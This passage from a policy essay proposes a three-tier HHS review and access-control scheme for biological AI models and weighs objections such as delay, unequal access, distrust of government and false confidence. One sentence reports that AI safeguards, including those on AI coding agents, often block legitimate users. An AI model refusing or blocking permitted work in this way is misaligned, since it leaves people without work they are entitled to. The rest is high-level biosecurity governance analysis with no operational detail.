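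At those deadlines, HHS would have at most about 16 models in triage, eight in the short check and four in full review at any time. The 5.5 reviewers would have no spare time for busy months, so seven would be safer. If the scheme covered only the 170 or so models a year that HHS funds, the work would take about 1,340 hours, a little more than one full-time job. HHS could write the requirement into its grants without a new law, as NIH did with the rules on altered genes.

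The rule for missed deadlines matters most in tier 3. If a missed deadline counted as approval, a staff shortage would let developers release the riskiest models without review, while if it counted as refusal, a model could wait indefinitely, as the 40 paused pathogen projects have. Limited access is a compromise in which the developer could run the model on its own computers and let approved users send it requests through an application programming interface (API), so nobody else would hold the weights.

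The panel could also choose limited access as its final decision. Chan and colleagues explain that biological models usually cannot recognize and refuse malicious requests, so preventing misuse depends mostly on controlling who may use them. Carter and Butchello would match access to risk. For their second-highest level, any identifiable user with a legitimate affiliation could use the model through an API, but only those with a reason for needing it could download it. For the highest, a download would require a specific project, which the developer could confirm from grant documents or with a colleague of the applicant.

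Such checks are a lot to ask of a small university laboratory. Carter and Butchello therefore recommend shared platforms that would host models and check users, and NTI's *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models* proposes that NIH and other government funders support them. CEPI, an international foundation that funds vaccine development, plans to tier access to its own pandemic tools by how dangerous their misuse could be. But there is no agreed definition of the tiers yet. After NTI published Carter and Butchello's framework, Jaime Yassif of NTI described a clearly defined set of tiers as the organization's next step.

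### Objections to the scheme

Delay is the most common objection. The virologists who opposed wider review of pathogen research in 2023 argued that even fast checks slow urgent work, and the same could be true of models that help design vaccines. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) notes that RAND wants to protect the same biological tools and datasets contributing to medical advances. Safeguards often block legitimate users too, and interviews by NTI suggest that this already happens with AI coding agents.

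Under the three-tier scheme, 88% of developers would wait a week at most, and many could file the form while finishing their paper. The 82 harmless models in tier 2 would wait up to a month, a real delay but a modest one compared with the months journals often take to publish. Emergencies need separate treatment. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a major outbreak, and HHS could likewise let developers release models of that pathogen immediately. Developers should also be able to appeal to someone other than the reviewers who decided their case.

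Limits on access could be unfair to scientists at new institutes in poor countries, who would find it harder to prove a legitimate affiliation than scientists at famous universities. Carter and Butchello's interviewees stressed the need for flexibility, and one wanted a person rather than software to judge applications. An API can also widen access, because users don't need the computers and technical skills to run the model themselves.

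Distrust of the US government is harder to fix. One interviewee thought some scientists would be afraid to identify themselves in case their interests made them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. That fear is reasonable after 2025, when NIH paused projects that its own experts did not consider dangerous. An independent organization might be a better host for the models than HHS, even if HHS assigned their tiers.

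More fundamentally, clearance could create false confidence. Users might treat a tier 1 model as safe even though a reviewer had spent only two hours on it. Calling the result a "declaration" rather than an "approval" might help a little. HHS would also need to measure how often triage fails, which is difficult because only two of the 743 models it cleared in a year would be of concern. A thorough audit of 50 chosen at random would have about a 13% chance of including at least one of them.

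A better test would be to include known risky models among those under review without telling the reviewers. The 13 tools that the Global Risk Index rated Red would be obvious candidates, with names and other identifying details removed. But 13 is a small sample. If the reviewers caught 12, the 95% confidence interval for their true success rate would run from about 64% to almost 100%. HHS would need several years of such tests to know whether it was missing two models a year or six.

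Publishing the results would be risky, because attackers could use a list of tier 3 models to decide which tools to look for. Halstead recommends keeping such risk assessments private, and Epoch removed safeguard information from its public database, though researchers with a legitimate interest can request it. HHS could publish the number of models in each tier, its decision times and its test scores without naming the models. Outsiders would then know more about HHS's performance than they ever learned about P3CO review, but they still could not check individual decisions.
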